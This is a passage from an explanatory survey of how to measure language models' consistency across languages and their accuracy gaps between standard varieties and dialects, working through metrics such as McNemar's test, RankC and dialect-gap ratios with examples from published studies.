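Even for a strong model, a single language can account for much of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without using certain related words, in 30 languages. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.4 scored 58 in Arabic and between 79 and 100 in every other language. Leaving out Arabic would halve the gap, from 42 points to 21, but reduce the standard deviation only from 8.6 to 6.3. A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain the low Arabic score, since GPT-5.4 scored 88 in Irish. Claude Opus 4.8 also had its lowest score in Arabic, so the Arabic version of the game may be harder.

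A model's average loss relative to English can hide a large loss in one language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models on parallel items in English and 13 other languages. Two of the models, Jeffan-27B-1211 and liquamen, lost an average of 3.5 and 3.7 points respectively relative to English. Liquamen lost at most 6.5 points in any language, while Jeffan lost 15.0 in Tamil. Without Tamil, Jeffan's average loss would be about a point smaller than liquamen's. Across all 14 languages, the standard deviation of accuracy is 3.8 points for Jeffan and 1.6 for liquamen, but 1 minus the variance is nearly the same for both, at 99.85% and 99.97%.

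Developers may report only averages across languages. In its September 2026 report on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives an average of 94.0% over 42 languages on Global MMLU, an exam-style test. It also gives an average of 93.0% over English and ten Indian languages on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge. The Global MMLU languages range from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. If the model scored 95% in 41 of these languages, it could score 53% in the last one and still average 94.0%.

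## Whether a model gives the same answer in two languages

Equal accuracy in two languages doesn't mean equal answers, as the invented results for model B showed.

Suppose a model answers 100 parallel items in English and Hindi and gets 70 right in each. If success in one language has no connection with success in the other, these are the expected counts:

| | Right in Hindi | Wrong in Hindi | Total |
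|---|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Wrong in English | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The same totals allow very different counts inside the table. The model can get at most 70 items right in both languages, if it gets the same ones right in each. It must get at least 40 right in both, because the 30 items missed in English and the 30 missed in Hindi cover no more than 60 of the 100. In general, if the accuracies are a and b, the share right in both lies between a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b.

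| | Same items right | No connection | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 70 | 49 | 40 |
| Right only in English | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Right only in Hindi | 0 | 21 | 30 |
| Wrong in both languages | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Identical answers | 70 to 100 | 49 to 58 | 40 |

The last row assumes that each item has a single right answer. Some of its entries are ranges because, when a model gets an item wrong in both languages, its two answers may or may not match.

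McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the two counts of items that are right in one language and wrong in the other:

statistic = (right only in English − right only in Hindi)² ÷ (right only in English + right only in Hindi)

If the model were equally accurate in both languages, each of these items would be equally likely to fall on either side. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so researchers call the difference significant when the statistic is above that value. With the least possible overlap, the two counts are 30 and 30 and the statistic is 0, although the model gives different answers to 60 of the 100 items. Researchers can therefore use the test to detect a difference in accuracy, but not to show that the answers are the same.

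### Scores for multiple-choice questions

Han and colleagues measure item-level consistency directly with a multilingual consistency score (MLC), the share of items for which a model's top choice is the same in two languages. The score requires no answer key and counts shared wrong answers the same as shared right ones.

An older measure, which Jiang and colleagues used in 2020, divides the number of items a model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. It gives 100%, 54% and 40% for the three columns above. Because it leaves out shared wrong answers, it tends to be low when a model gets few items right. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) proposes RankC, which is meant not to depend on right answers.

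RankC compares the model's whole ranking of the candidate answers. For each question, an evaluator takes the top candidate in both languages, then the top two, the top three and so on, and calculates what share of them the two languages have in common. The score for the question is a weighted average of these overlaps, and RankC is the average over all questions. With N candidates:

weight of the top j = e^(N − j) ÷ sum of e^(N − k) for k from 1 to N

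Here e is about 2.718, so each weight is about 2.7 times the next. Suppose a model ranks four candidates for the capital of Australia, in English and in Swahili:

| Candidates compared | English | Swahili | Overlap | Weight | Overlap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | Canberra | Canberra | 1 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| Top 2 | Canberra, Sydney | Canberra, Perth | 1/2 | 0.237 | 0.118 |
| Top 3 | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | Canberra, Perth, Melbourne | 2/3 | 0.087 | 0.058 |
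| Top 4 | All four | All four | 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

The score is 0.85. If the Swahili ranking were Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne, Perth, the overlap would be 0 for the top candidate and 1 for the top two, three and four, and the score would be 0.36. MLC would count the first pair of rankings as a match and the second as a mismatch.

Han and colleagues argue that the order of the lower candidates is often irrelevant and can distort the result. A user who asks for a country's capital sees only the top answer, so MLC describes that user's experience better than RankC does. RankC gives more information about how similarly the model treats a question in the two languages, but calculating it requires the model's probability for every candidate.

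A RankC value is also harder to interpret. With ten candidates, the weight on matching top answers is about 0.63, so two languages whose top answers always match score at least 63%. Qi and colleagues therefore treat a score of around 63% or more as high consistency. But two languages can reach 63% when their top answers match on only about 42% of questions, if their rankings are identical except that the top two candidates are swapped on the remaining questions.

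Qi and colleagues tested RankC on 6,792 factual questions in 17 languages. RankC averaged between 25% and 32% for their three main models, all of which predate the era of chat assistants. The largest of four BLOOM models, with about five times as many parameters as the smallest, scored 4.8 points higher than the smallest on accuracy but only 2.1 points higher on RankC. They conclude that size improves accuracy but not consistency. However, average RankC and average accuracy have a correlation of 0.98 across the nine models in their full results. RankC is calculated without the correct answers, but it still tends to rise with accuracy because a model that knows a fact in two languages ranks the same candidate first in both.

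Consistency may also predict whether an edit made in one language carries over to another. Qi and colleagues edited BLOOM in English so that it would name Microsoft rather than Apple as Steve Jobs's employer. Microsoft's share of the probability given to the two names rose from 7% to 63% in English and from 7% to 66% in Spanish, which had a RankC of 52% with English. In Greek, which had a RankC of 24% with English, it rose only from 1% to 3%. They tried only a handful of facts, but the pattern was similar for the others.

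A model can get a high consistency score by choosing the same option regardless of the question. Gemma 3 1B was about as accurate as guessing on the three-option test, yet its answers in two languages matched 86.2% of the time. Independent random guesses would match only a third of the time, so the model probably picked the same option for most items.

Han and colleagues also divide MLC by the average accuracy in the two languages to compare language pairs within a model. This measure would be misleading for comparing models. Dividing the published averages gives about 2.6 for Gemma 3 1B, 1.1 for GPT-4o and 1.0 for Qwen3 14B, so Gemma, which was probably guessing, scores far higher than the others. Cohen's kappa between the two languages' answers handles this case better because it subtracts the matches that come from always favouring one option.

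### Comparing free-text answers

Two good explanations of the same topic rarely have the same wording, so an evaluator has to compare what they say. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, propose to translate first and then evaluate. They put 150 questions on topics such as chemistry and African history to 12 models in English and 30 other languages, and translated the other answers into English with Meta's NLLB system. A language model then split each answer into separate claims and checked which of them the other answer supported:

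precision = claims in the translated answer that the English answer supports ÷ all claims in the translated answer

recall = claims in the English answer that the translated answer supports ÷ all claims in the English answer

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score includes recall to penalise short answers. In one case, Llama 3 8B explained Mendel's laws of inheritance in 365 words in English, while its Hindi answer was 85 words in translation and contradicted the English one. If an English answer contains 20 claims and a Hindi one contains five, four of which match, precision is 0.80 but recall is 0.20, and the score is 0.32.

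GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.68. It scored 0.74 in Romance languages such as Spanish and 0.60 in Dravidian languages such as Tamil. Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B scored 0.61 in Romance languages and 0.06 in Dravidian languages.

Part of any shortfall comes from the translation. To estimate how much, Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, then compared each with its original. The scores ranged from 0.86 in Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 in Russian and Spanish, although the content should have been the same. This check uses two translations and the real test uses only one, so it may overstate the loss. The measured loss also includes mistakes by the model that compares the claims. Native speakers of the ten languages gave the translations into English an average rating of 4.26 out of 5 for preserving the information.

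Translation error therefore limits what small differences can show, but it can't explain the largest ones, because the same translator handled both models' Dravidian answers and GPT-4o still scored ten times as high as Aya. A score of 0.68 is harder to interpret on its own. GPT-4o would probably mention somewhat different facts if asked the same question twice in English, and only a comparison of pairs of English answers could show how much of the remaining 0.32 is due to language. The score also uses English as the reference, so a Tamil answer loses precision for including a true and useful fact that the English answer left out.

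A model can be consistent in one respect but not in another. Gupta and colleagues also compared replies to people in distress, using three classifiers that detect whether a reply expresses emotion, acknowledges the person's situation or asks about their feelings. Two replies matched only if all three gave the same result for both. Aya Expanse 8B was more consistent than Gemini 2.0 Flash on this measure (0.65 versus 0.60) but far less consistent on information (0.42 versus 0.64).

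### Separating consistency from accuracy

If every question has one right answer, a model that is always correct is also perfectly consistent. High accuracy means high consistency even when the model makes some mistakes, as it did for GPT-6.1's verdicts as a judge. When a new method raises both accuracy and consistency, consistency may have risen only because the model now gets more answers right.

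Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, separate the two effects. They take the model's answers to the same question in two languages and sort each pair into one of three groups: both right, one right or both wrong. Within each group, they measure how often the baseline method gives the same answer in both languages. They then calculate how consistent the new method would be if it kept those rates and changed only the sizes of the groups:

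expected consistency = sum over the three groups of (baseline's rate of identical answers × new method's share of pairs)

Here is an invented example:

| Group | Baseline's rate of identical answers | Baseline's share of pairs | New method's share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| One right | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The baseline's consistency is 40 + 0 + 9 = 49%. The new method's expected consistency is 60 + 0 + 6 = 66%. If its observed consistency is 72%, accuracy accounts for 17 points of the 23-point rise, and the other 6 are unexplained.

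Diskind and colleagues applied this to questions in 13 languages about 2,000 subjects from the knowledge base Wikidata. In the baseline, the model answered directly in the language of the question. In the alternatives, it worked through the question in that language, in a language it chose, or in all 13 languages separately before combining the answers. The gains in the table are calculated from unrounded figures.

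| Method | Observed consistency | Expected consistency | Gain beyond expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 49.8% | | |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 58.5% | 56.8% | +1.7 |
| Reasoning in a language the model chooses | 70.8% | 66.4% | +4.3 |
| Reasoning in all 13 languages | 74.1% | 68.1% | +6.0 |

Higher accuracy alone would produce about three quarters of the rise from 49.8% to 74.1%. To test whether the rest was chance, Diskind and colleagues used the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the methods within each of the three groups and pools the results. They also fitted a logistic regression. For pairs in the same group, the odds of an identical answer were about 2.4 times as high with the 13-language method as with the baseline. Both results were highly significant, but the standard versions of these analyses treat every pair as independent, even though one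 question in 13 languages yields 78 pairs.

Two right answers to a factual question always match, and a right answer never matches a wrong one, so the extra 6 points in the invented example can come only from pairs that are wrong in both languages. The new method must therefore give the same wrong answer in 60% of those pairs instead of 30%. The same reasoning should apply to the real result. The 13-language method was about 72% accurate with a majority vote, so at most about 28% of its pairs can be wrong in both languages. To produce the whole gain, the share of those pairs with matching answers would have to rise by at least 21 percentage points.

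That is plausible, because the method consults the same 13 languages whichever one the user writes in, so it tends to reach the same answer, right or wrong. Some of the gain may also come from marking errors. A language model judged both whether answers were correct and whether they matched, and it could accept a full name, reject a partial one and still call the two answers consistent. The set of questions answered wrongly in both languages also changes with the method. The questions a better method still gets wrong may be those with a popular wrong answer, which would raise consistency without any change in how the model treats a given question.

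Giving the same wrong answer in every language makes a model more predictable, as Diskind and colleagues point out, but it may not be an improvement. A bilingual user who checks an answer in a second language no longer sees the conflict that would have warned them of a possible error.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. It tested INCLINE, a method that adjusts a model's internal representations while the model runs, to bring other languages closer to English. With adjustments fitted on factual questions, INCLINE raised an Aya model's RankC on a four-option exam by 26.5 points but lowered its accuracy by 27.2 points, to about the level of guessing. The model had begun to choose the same option letter nearly every time. Expected consistency would fall with accuracy,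 so the three-group calculation would probably show a very large gain. The calculation can show that consistency rose for reasons other than accuracy, but not that the model improved.

### When only the language of the instructions changes

Most of these tests translate the whole question, but *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) translated only the instructions and left the texts unchanged. Six models answered yes or no to whether a text mentioned a human rights violation. One data set held 1,000 Russian and Ukrainian Telegram posts, and the other held 1,000 English news items about attacks on human rights defenders. The instructions came in languages including English, Russian, Chinese, Lingala and Burmese.

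Two scores measure each model's stability across languages. The language robustness score is 1 minus the coefficient of variation of F1. F1 here combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The language stability score is the share of McNemar tests that show no significant difference between a model's results with English instructions and its results with instructions in another language.

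| Model | Average F1 | Robustness score | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.800 | 0.986 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.776 | 0.979 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.773 | 0.964 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.687 | 0.960 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.663 | 0.918 | 0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.564 | 0.740 | 0.00 |

DeepSeek looks almost perfectly stable on one score and completely unstable on the other, where it ties with Mistral. The robustness score measures the size of the differences. DeepSeek's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.028 between instruction languages, or 3.6% of its average. The stability score registers only whether a difference is statistically detectable, and with 1,000 items a small difference can be. These invented results show how the verdict depends on the number of items:

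| Items | Right only with English instructions | Right only with the other instructions | Accuracy gap | Items that change between right and wrong | McNemar statistic | Counts as stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 15 | 2.5 points | 5.5% | 11.4 | No |
| 200 | 8 | 3 | 2.5 points | 5.5% | 2.3 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 150 | 150 | 0 points | 30% | 0 | Yes |

The model behaves the same way in the top two rows, but 200 items are too few to detect the difference between languages. An evaluator could therefore raise a model's stability score by testing it on fewer items. In the bottom row, the model is right in one language and wrong in the other on 30% of the items, but it still counts as stable because these changes cancel out.

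A test can miss a difference that exists, so a non-significant result does not show that a model is stable. To show stability, an evaluator can decide in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, say 3 points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. A small sample gives a wide interval, which makes this check harder to pass. An evaluator could detect the case in the bottom row by measuring the share of items whose label changes with the instruction language.

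Nemkova and colleagues conclude that the effect of the instruction language is detectable but negligible in practice for the four stronger models. The F1 figures support this for overall performance, but not for individual posts. All four stronger models were right in every instruction language on 34.3% of the Telegram posts, while Llama and Mistral were both right in every language on 5.3%. These percentages also depend on ordinary errors and disagreements between models, so they can't show how often changing the instruction language changed a model's answer.

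GPT-4.1 mini shares the top stability score with Gemini, yet it missed about 45% of the violations.

### Whether the answers should be the same

All of these scores treat a difference between languages as a fault. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Whether a statement is true does not depend on the language that expresses it.
2. A faithful translation asks the same question as the original.
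3. A question has one right answer.

If all three hold, a model that gives different answers in two languages must be wrong in at least one of them. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) find that most multilingual medical tests rely on this reasoning without defending it. Two of the tests they review translate a Spanish medical licensing exam and treat the Spanish doctors' answers as correct in every language.

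Few people would dispute that truth is independent of language. For example, a drug acts on the body the same way whether it is described in Hindi or German. Some researchers object that a single medical standard leaves out traditions such as Traditional Chinese Medicine. This objection covers both what practitioners recommend, which varies by tradition, and whether the treatment works, which is unaffected by the language of the person asking.

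The premise about translation is much weaker, because many questions leave out the place they are about. In their 2026 comparison, Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal. The usual answer is yes for someone asking in English and no for someone asking in Japanese. The two speakers probably have different countries in mind, so even an accurate translation changes the question.

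Law and medicine have many such cases. To decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, American guidelines combine bone density with a fracture-risk tool that uses about ten variables. Guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables besides bone density, sex and age. Bui and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Dey and colleagues on a chatbot that gave Indian women advice about sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost marks on a test built on American norms because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law.

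However, a user's language doesn't reliably indicate where they are. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. A model that adapts its answer to the language alone would have to guess the user's location. It could instead ask where the user is, or say that the answer depends on the country and give the main cases. Such an answer would be longer, but it could be the same in every language and still be right for each user.

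Some differences between languages are hard to defend as cultural adaptation. Bui and colleagues cite Xu and Hu, who gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 mental health tasks in English and Chinese. With Chinese prompts, the models gave more stigmatising answers and underestimated how severe a person's depression was. Local custom might justify talking about depression differently, but not estimating its severity less accurately.

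Many everyday questions have no single right answer. *Overview and Joint Report of the Robustness and Consistency Task* (Karlgren, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared test of 18 questions, mostly about values and customs, with versions in 15 languages. One question asks for ten vegetables, and another asks what is typically on a breakfast table. A model can answer these differently in different languages without making a mistake, and identical answers could mean that it is describing an English breakfast in every language.

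Karlgren and colleagues consider it generally desirable for a model to adapt its style to the user, as people do in conversation, but they see a risk if the content also changes with the user's group. Llama 3.3 70B opened most of its replies with sympathy in most languages, but its advice differed between languages in how much weight it gave to the user's own well-being and to the effect on other people. One question came from someone whose partner had taken their car keys and would not let them see friends alone. It could do harm if replies to that question differ in whether they recognise a possible danger, though a difference in tone may not. The observations come from reading the replies, without scoring or counting, so they show that such differences occur but not how often.

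Professionals disagree about what models should do. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between two positions: that language should not influence a medical answer, which should rest on current scientific knowledge, or that the answer should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the language. These are the averages over the three countries:

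| Profession | Respondents | Preferred the same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|
| Language technology researchers | 121 | 61.2% |
| Medical professionals | 170 | 53.7% |
| Anthropologists | 57 | 19.2% |

Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States preferred uniform answers to adapted ones. Many doctors could think that answers should follow both the science and the guidelines of the patient's country, but respondents could not choose that position, so the split may partly reflect how they interpreted the two options. Bui and colleagues also found no study of whether patients do better with uniform or adapted answers, and no medical test that separates questions with one answer everywhere from those whose answer depends on the place.

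Outside medicine, GeoMLAMA already allows such a separation. It has 125 questions in each language about customs, rules and geography, with the right answers for different countries. In the comparison by Qi and colleagues, the right answer differs between English and Chinese for 100 of these questions and between English and Persian for 60. On questions like these, an evaluator can score each answer against the local one without considering whether the answers match across languages.

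Qi and colleagues used GeoMLAMA to check whether training a model to be consistent erases local knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to agree across languages on general facts, then tested it on the questions whose right answers differ between languages. Accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +4.2 points. This is only weak evidence that consistency training preserves local knowledge, because the test is small and consistency rose by less than 5 points on these questions, so the training changed the answers too little to do much harm.

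After consistency training on common-sense questions, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on open-ended questions about daily life fell by 4.3 points in languages other than English and by 0.9 points in English. In most other combinations of model and training data, accuracy outside English changed by less than 1 point.

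## Accuracy gaps between a standard variety and its dialects

A model can be equally accurate in English and Finnish and still do worse when a Finnish user writes in dialect. Evaluators measure that loss as a dialect gap. They use four formulas, in which s is the score on the standard variety and d the score on a dialect:

signed gap = s − d

absolute gap = |s − d|

relative gap = (s − d) ÷ s

ratio = d ÷ s

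A positive signed gap means the model does worse on the dialect. The absolute gap drops the sign, and the dialectal score in the 2024 toxicity study is 1 minus the average absolute gap. Faisal and colleagues use the signed relative gap for *DIALECTBENCH*. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio. The ratio equals 1 minus the relative gap, so these two measures rank models identically.

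The table applies all four to NeMo's toxicity ratings from the 2024 study, sorted into three classes. The signed and absolute gaps are in percentage points.

| Cluster | Standard variety | Average of the dialects | Signed gap | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish (23 dialects) | 53.7% | 41.2% | +12.5 | 12.5 | +23% | 0.77 |
| Arabic (8 dialects) | 57.8% | 53.5% | +4.3 | 4.3 | +7% | 0.93 |
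| Kurdish (1 dialect) | 34.0% | 38.3% | −4.3 | 4.3 | −13% | 1.13 |

NeMo is less accurate on every Finnish dialect than on standard Finnish, so the signed and absolute gaps are the same size. Subtracting this 12.5-point gap from 100% gives the published Finnish score of 87.5%.

### What the absolute value hides

Arabic and Kurdish have the same published score, 95.7%, for opposite reasons. NeMo is less accurate on all eight Arabic dialects than on standard Arabic. For Kurdish, Faisal and colleagues treated Central Kurdish as the standard and Northern Kurdish as the dialect, and NeMo is 4.3 points more accurate on the dialect. The formula counts this advantage as inconsistency, so lowering NeMo's accuracy on Northern Kurdish to the 34.0% it achieves on Central Kurdish would raise the Kurdish score to 100%.

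Averages of signed gaps can also be misleading, because positive and negative gaps cancel out. Phi-3's accuracy on the eight Arabic dialects ranges from 4.2 points below standard Arabic to 3.4 points above it. Its signed gaps average −0.3 points, while its absolute gaps average 2.0 points. Publishing the signed gap for each dialect avoids both problems.

### When a ratio and a gap disagree

A model with a larger gap between its standard and dialect scores can still have a higher ratio of dialect score to standard score if its standard score is also higher. Mizumoto and colleagues had models translate Japanese dialects into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. On one set of sentences, Llama's score fell from 0.274 for standard Japanese to 0.230 for the dialects, and the score of Swallow, a Llama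 model with further training in Japanese, fell from 0.322 to 0.272. Swallow's gap is larger than Llama's (0.050 against 0.044), but its ratio is slightly higher (0.845 against 0.839).

Mizumoto and colleagues prefer the ratio because a gap depends on the baseline score, which makes models and tasks hard to compare. The dialect scores themselves are more useful to a dialect speaker choosing between these two models, and Swallow's is clearly higher.

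Dividing by the baseline can produce extreme values when the baseline is very low. *DIALECTBENCH* reports a relative gap of −1,162.7% for Sorbian on the task of finding names in text, using models trained on the cluster's main variety. The varieties must therefore have averaged more than 12 times the baseline score. Because F1 scores cannot exceed 100, the baseline was at most about 8. The Sorbian cluster pulls the task average down to −28.6%, which suggests that models generally do better on dialects. If every cluster counts equally, the average without Sorbian is at least +15%.

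Chance accuracy also distorts the relative gap and the ratio. A model that understands nothing of a dialect still gets half of two-option questions right by guessing, so its ratio can't fall far below 0.5. Here are invented results for two models on such a test. The last column is calculated after rescaling each accuracy so that guessing counts as 0.

| | Standard | Dialect | Gap | Ratio | Ratio after rescaling |
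|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Model Y | 60% | 54% | 6 points | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Before rescaling, Y has a slightly better ratio. But Y is only 10 points above chance on the standard variety and loses 6 of them on the dialect, while X is 40 points above chance and loses 10. Rescaling doubles both gaps, so Y's is still smaller, but X now has the better ratio.

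Random guessing would be right a third of the time on NeMo's three-class ratings. When accuracy is rescaled so that chance is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, NeMo scores 31% in standard Finnish and 12% in the dialects, and the ratio of dialect to standard accuracy drops from 0.77 to 0.38. In Kurdish, the rescaled scores are 1.0% for the standard variety and 7.5% for dialect, a ratio of more than 7. Rescaling is therefore useful only when the model scores well above chance on the standard variety.

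### Choosing the baseline

The published dialectal score for NeMo in Chinese, 97.1%, uses Cantonese as the standard variety. The same accuracies give other scores with other baselines:

| Standard variety | Absolute gaps to the other two | Average gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantonese (57.4%) | 1.1 and 4.7 | 2.9 | 97.1% |
| Simplified characters (58.5%) | 1.1 and 5.8 | 3.45 | about 96.6% |
| Traditional characters (52.7%) | 4.7 and 5.8 | 5.25 | about 94.8% |

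The baseline can also come from outside the cluster. *DIALECTBENCH* reports two relative gaps for models trained only on English, one against English and one against the main variety of each cluster. In part-of-speech tagging, the average gap was 27.4% against English and 6.7% against the main variety. The gap against English includes differences between languages, so it is a poor measure of differences between dialects.

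*Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) compares each variety's translation score with that of the best-performing variety of the same language. This gap can never be negative, and it measures how far a variety falls short of the model's best score in that language, regardless of which variety has official status. In the toxicity study, this baseline would often differ from the standard variety, which had the highest accuracy in six of the ten clusters for NeMo and in only two for Phi-3. The best-performing variety can also differ between models, so two models' gaps may have different baselines.

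### How researchers make dialect test sets

The cheapest method is to have software rewrite standard text by rule. The software can convert any existing test and switch a single dialect feature on or off, which helps researchers find which features cause errors. Multi-VALUE, which produced the English dialect text in the toxicity study, draws its rules from eWAVE, an atlas of 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. The atlas doesn't cover spelling or vocabulary.

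*DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) found that text made from these rules often sounds exaggerated or dated. An earlier system that combined eWAVE with a language model had turned a question about keeping sheets tidy into "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators called archaic. It had also kept the American "linen closet", which is a "hot press" in Ireland. When linguists rated how common each grammatical feature is in their own variety, their ratings matched the eWAVE atlas for only about a third of the features. Oh and colleagues used the linguists' corrections, along with rules for spelling and vocabulary, to guide the language models that wrote the new test. Native speakers preferred the new text to the earlier system's in about 99% of comparisons.

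Machine translation can produce text in any variety the system supports, but its errors can add to the accuracy gap, as they may have for traditional Chinese characters.

Native speakers can rewrite standard test items in their own variety. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Annotators with a background in computer science rewrote the programming problems. Other AAVE speakers checked that the text sounded natural, and people who do not speak AAVE checked that it kept all the numbers and conditions. Such a test can show how much accuracy changes when only the wording changes. Rewriting by hand is expensive, however, and someone who starts from a standard sentence may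 keep more of its structure than they would when writing freely.

Recordings and texts that people produce for their own purposes are the most authentic, but they rarely have a standard counterpart with the same content, so if a model does worse on them, the topic or the sound quality may be the cause rather than the dialect. The recordings that Mizumoto and colleagues used are a compromise. Speakers of 20 Japanese dialects read sentences in standard Japanese and said them aloud in their own dialect, so the content is parallel and the voices are real, but the speakers did not choose what to say.

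### Vietnamese dialects

Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, had native speakers and long-term residents of six regions rewrite 400 standard items into 2,400 dialect versions. The tasks were to recognise the emotion in a social media post, decide whether one statement follows from another, answer a question from a passage, and answer a multiple-choice reading question. The rewriters changed only the post, statement, or question and its options, and left the passages in standard Vietnamese.

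The table shows the average signed gaps of ten models in percentage points. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The second column gives the perplexity of each dialect version divided by that of its standard original, both computed with a small Qwen model.

| Region | Perplexity ratio | Gap, all tasks | Gap, questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 0.93 | −0.4 | +0.2 |
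| Southern | 1.49 | +1.8 | +2.3 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 1.90 | +2.4 | +6.7 |
| Thanh Hoa | 1.91 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 2.73 | +4.7 | +8.3 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | 3.33 | +6.2 | +9.8 |

Reporting only the overall average of 2.8 points would hide the losses in the last two regions. The models did slightly better on the Northern versions than on the originals, which is plausible because standard written Vietnamese is close to the Northern variety.

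GPT-4o had the highest score in standard Vietnamese, 77.8%, and the smallest average gap, about 1.0 point. Vistral 7B, a model built for Vietnamese, also had a small gap, 1.5 points, but averaged only 51.3% in standard Vietnamese. The smallest Qwen model scored 33% on the statement task in the standard variety and in all six dialects. This is about the level of guessing, so its gap of 0 does not show that it understands the dialects.

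Tran and colleagues also measured harmful flips, the share of items that a model answers correctly in standard Vietnamese but wrongly in dialect. The rate averaged 6.5% in the four Central regions, where the average gap was 3.9 points. A flip rate usually exceeds the gap because it excludes items that change from wrong to right, though the two figures here are also based on different scoring for question answering.

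Some flips may come from faulty rewrites. Two reviewers checked every rewrite, and in 6.5% of the ratings they judged that it did not preserve the meaning. In another 21.4%, they judged that it did so only partly. Unless later corrections fixed all of these, some of the models' "errors" were reasonable answers to a changed question. Tran and colleagues also picked items with many words that vary by region, so the gaps are probably larger than on ordinary Vietnamese text.

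### Dialect or merely unusual text

An accuracy gap on synthetic dialect text may arise because the model is weak in the dialect, or because the software that generated the text produced sentences nobody would write. One check is to alter the standard text in some other way, such as by adding typing errors, and see whether accuracy falls as much.

Lin and colleagues ran this check for AAVE. Typing errors and individual AAVE features inserted by rule both lowered accuracy, but by less than the versions written by AAVE speakers. The researchers attribute the difference partly to conversational habits that the rules don't cover. Odd spelling therefore doesn't fully explain the gap on the human-written versions, and a rule-based test would have understated that gap.

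The size of that gap still depended heavily on the task and the prompt. GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the standard problems and 71.6% of the AAVE versions. About 9 points of that 11.6-point gap came from the planning problems, where accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When GPT-4o was prompted to reason step by step, its accuracy on those problems fell only from 76.2% to 66.2%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering by default, had an overall gap of 2.6 points. All of these models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

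In the Vietnamese results, the accuracy gap tends to be larger in regions where the dialect wording is more unexpected. The correlation between the perplexity ratio and the average gap is 0.99, although it is based on only six regions. The pattern does not hold across tasks. The multiple-choice questions had the lowest perplexity ratio (1.44) but a larger gap (2.6 points) than the statement task (1.5 points), which had a ratio of 2.24. Unusual wording thus seems to matter, but how much depends on the task.

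If dialect speakers wrote the text, a gap caused by wording that is unusual for the model is still a dialect gap, because that wording is ordinary for them. In synthetic text, the unusual wording may instead be a conversion error. NeMo's 12.5-point gap in Finnish, for example, comes from software-generated text. Even the least affected of the 23 dialects lost 9.8 points. Conversion errors common to all the dialects could explain this, and so could a real weakness in dialectal Finnish. Telling which would require testing the model on versions of the same statements written by Finnish dialect speakers.

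*Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (Han, 2026) compares real Korean dialect with synthetic dialect generated by rules. Copies of Qwen3.8-27B were trained on one or the other, then tested on 1,000 real items from five regions. The table gives the results for the largest synthetic training set. The first task is scored with chrF, which measures how many character sequences an output shares with the reference.

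| Task | Before training | Real dialect | Synthetic dialect | Share of the real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put dialect into standard Korean (chrF) | 50.7 | 80.1 | 69.5 | 64% |
| Name the region (accuracy) | 24.7% | 79.4% | 74.6% | 91% |

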